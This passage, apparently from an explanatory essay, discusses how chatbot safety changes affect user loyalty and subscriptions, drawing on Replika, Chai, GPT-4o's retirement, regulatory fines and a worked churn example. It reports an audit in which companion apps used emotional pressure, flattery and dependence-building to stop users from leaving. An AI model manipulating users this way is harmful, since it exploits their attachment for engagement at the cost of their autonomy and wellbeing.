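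Even a flawless version of this study would be weak evidence about today's chatbots. GPT-J was far weaker than current models, and people who want an entertaining character may not react like people who want help with a tax form. The safety score measured offensive language, so a chatbot that flattered users or encouraged them to depend on it could score very well. The participants were also new users, so they had not lost anything, unlike the Replika and GPT-4o users who protested.

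More recently, De Freitas reported an audit of five large companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to say goodbye. One chatbot told the user that it existed only for them. In an experiment with a general sample of people, such manipulative tactics significantly increased engagement, so an app that dropped them would probably be used less in the short term. Dropping them could raise or lower retention, since a person who keeps talking for another ten minutes may become more attached or may resent it and cancel.

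Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of how flattery or refusals affect how many people keep paying for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's decisions hint at what it believes. Alongside GPT-4o's retirement, it promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy answers, and said it was working on a version for adults.

### When safety costs loyalty

A safety change can make most of a chatbot's users more loyal even as it drives away some of those who complain. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers, and 50 of them come for something the company removes. Twenty of those 50 cancel immediately. The other 950 subscribers like the service slightly better, and their monthly churn falls from 6.4 to 6.1 percent. For the first six months, the service has fewer subscribers than it would have had without the change, and from the seventh month it has slightly more. The protest is public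 during those first months, but the gain is visible only in the company's own records.

Reactions to safety changes depend on who uses the service. A parent may welcome a restriction that leaves an adult in a romantic relationship with a chatbot feeling bereaved. Replika built its product around relationships, so changing the chatbot's personality affected what many subscribers were paying for. Most people use ChatGPT for other things, and by January 2026 almost all of its users had moved on from GPT-4o.

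Users' reactions to a safety change also depend on what they had before. Chai's new users had no earlier version to compare the filtered chatbot with, while Replika's users compared the new version with a companion they missed. A company can reduce objections by adding safeguards before people become attached, or by letting existing users return to the old version, as Replika did. But returning also restores the risk for the people most attached to that version. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that relationships with chatbots will end more often as regulators require protections for vulnerable users, and that no platform has yet designed a deliberate way to end them.

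Regulators and investors can also make it expensive to keep the riskier version. The Italian authority later fined Luka €5 million, according to its press release, and Luka challenged the decision in court. The fine is roughly what 80,000 Replika subscribers on the annual plan pay in a year, and 80,000 is almost a third of the subscribers Replika had in March 2023. Tong notes that many leading venture capital firms avoid businesses linked to pornography. A company may therefore accept losing some customers to satisfy regulators and investors.

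Retention is a poor measure of success for some safety changes. If OpenAI changed a model to reduce excessive reliance on it, some users would use ChatGPT less or stop paying, which could mean the change had worked. Others might cancel because they had lost a harmless source of comfort, and payment records would not distinguish the two groups.
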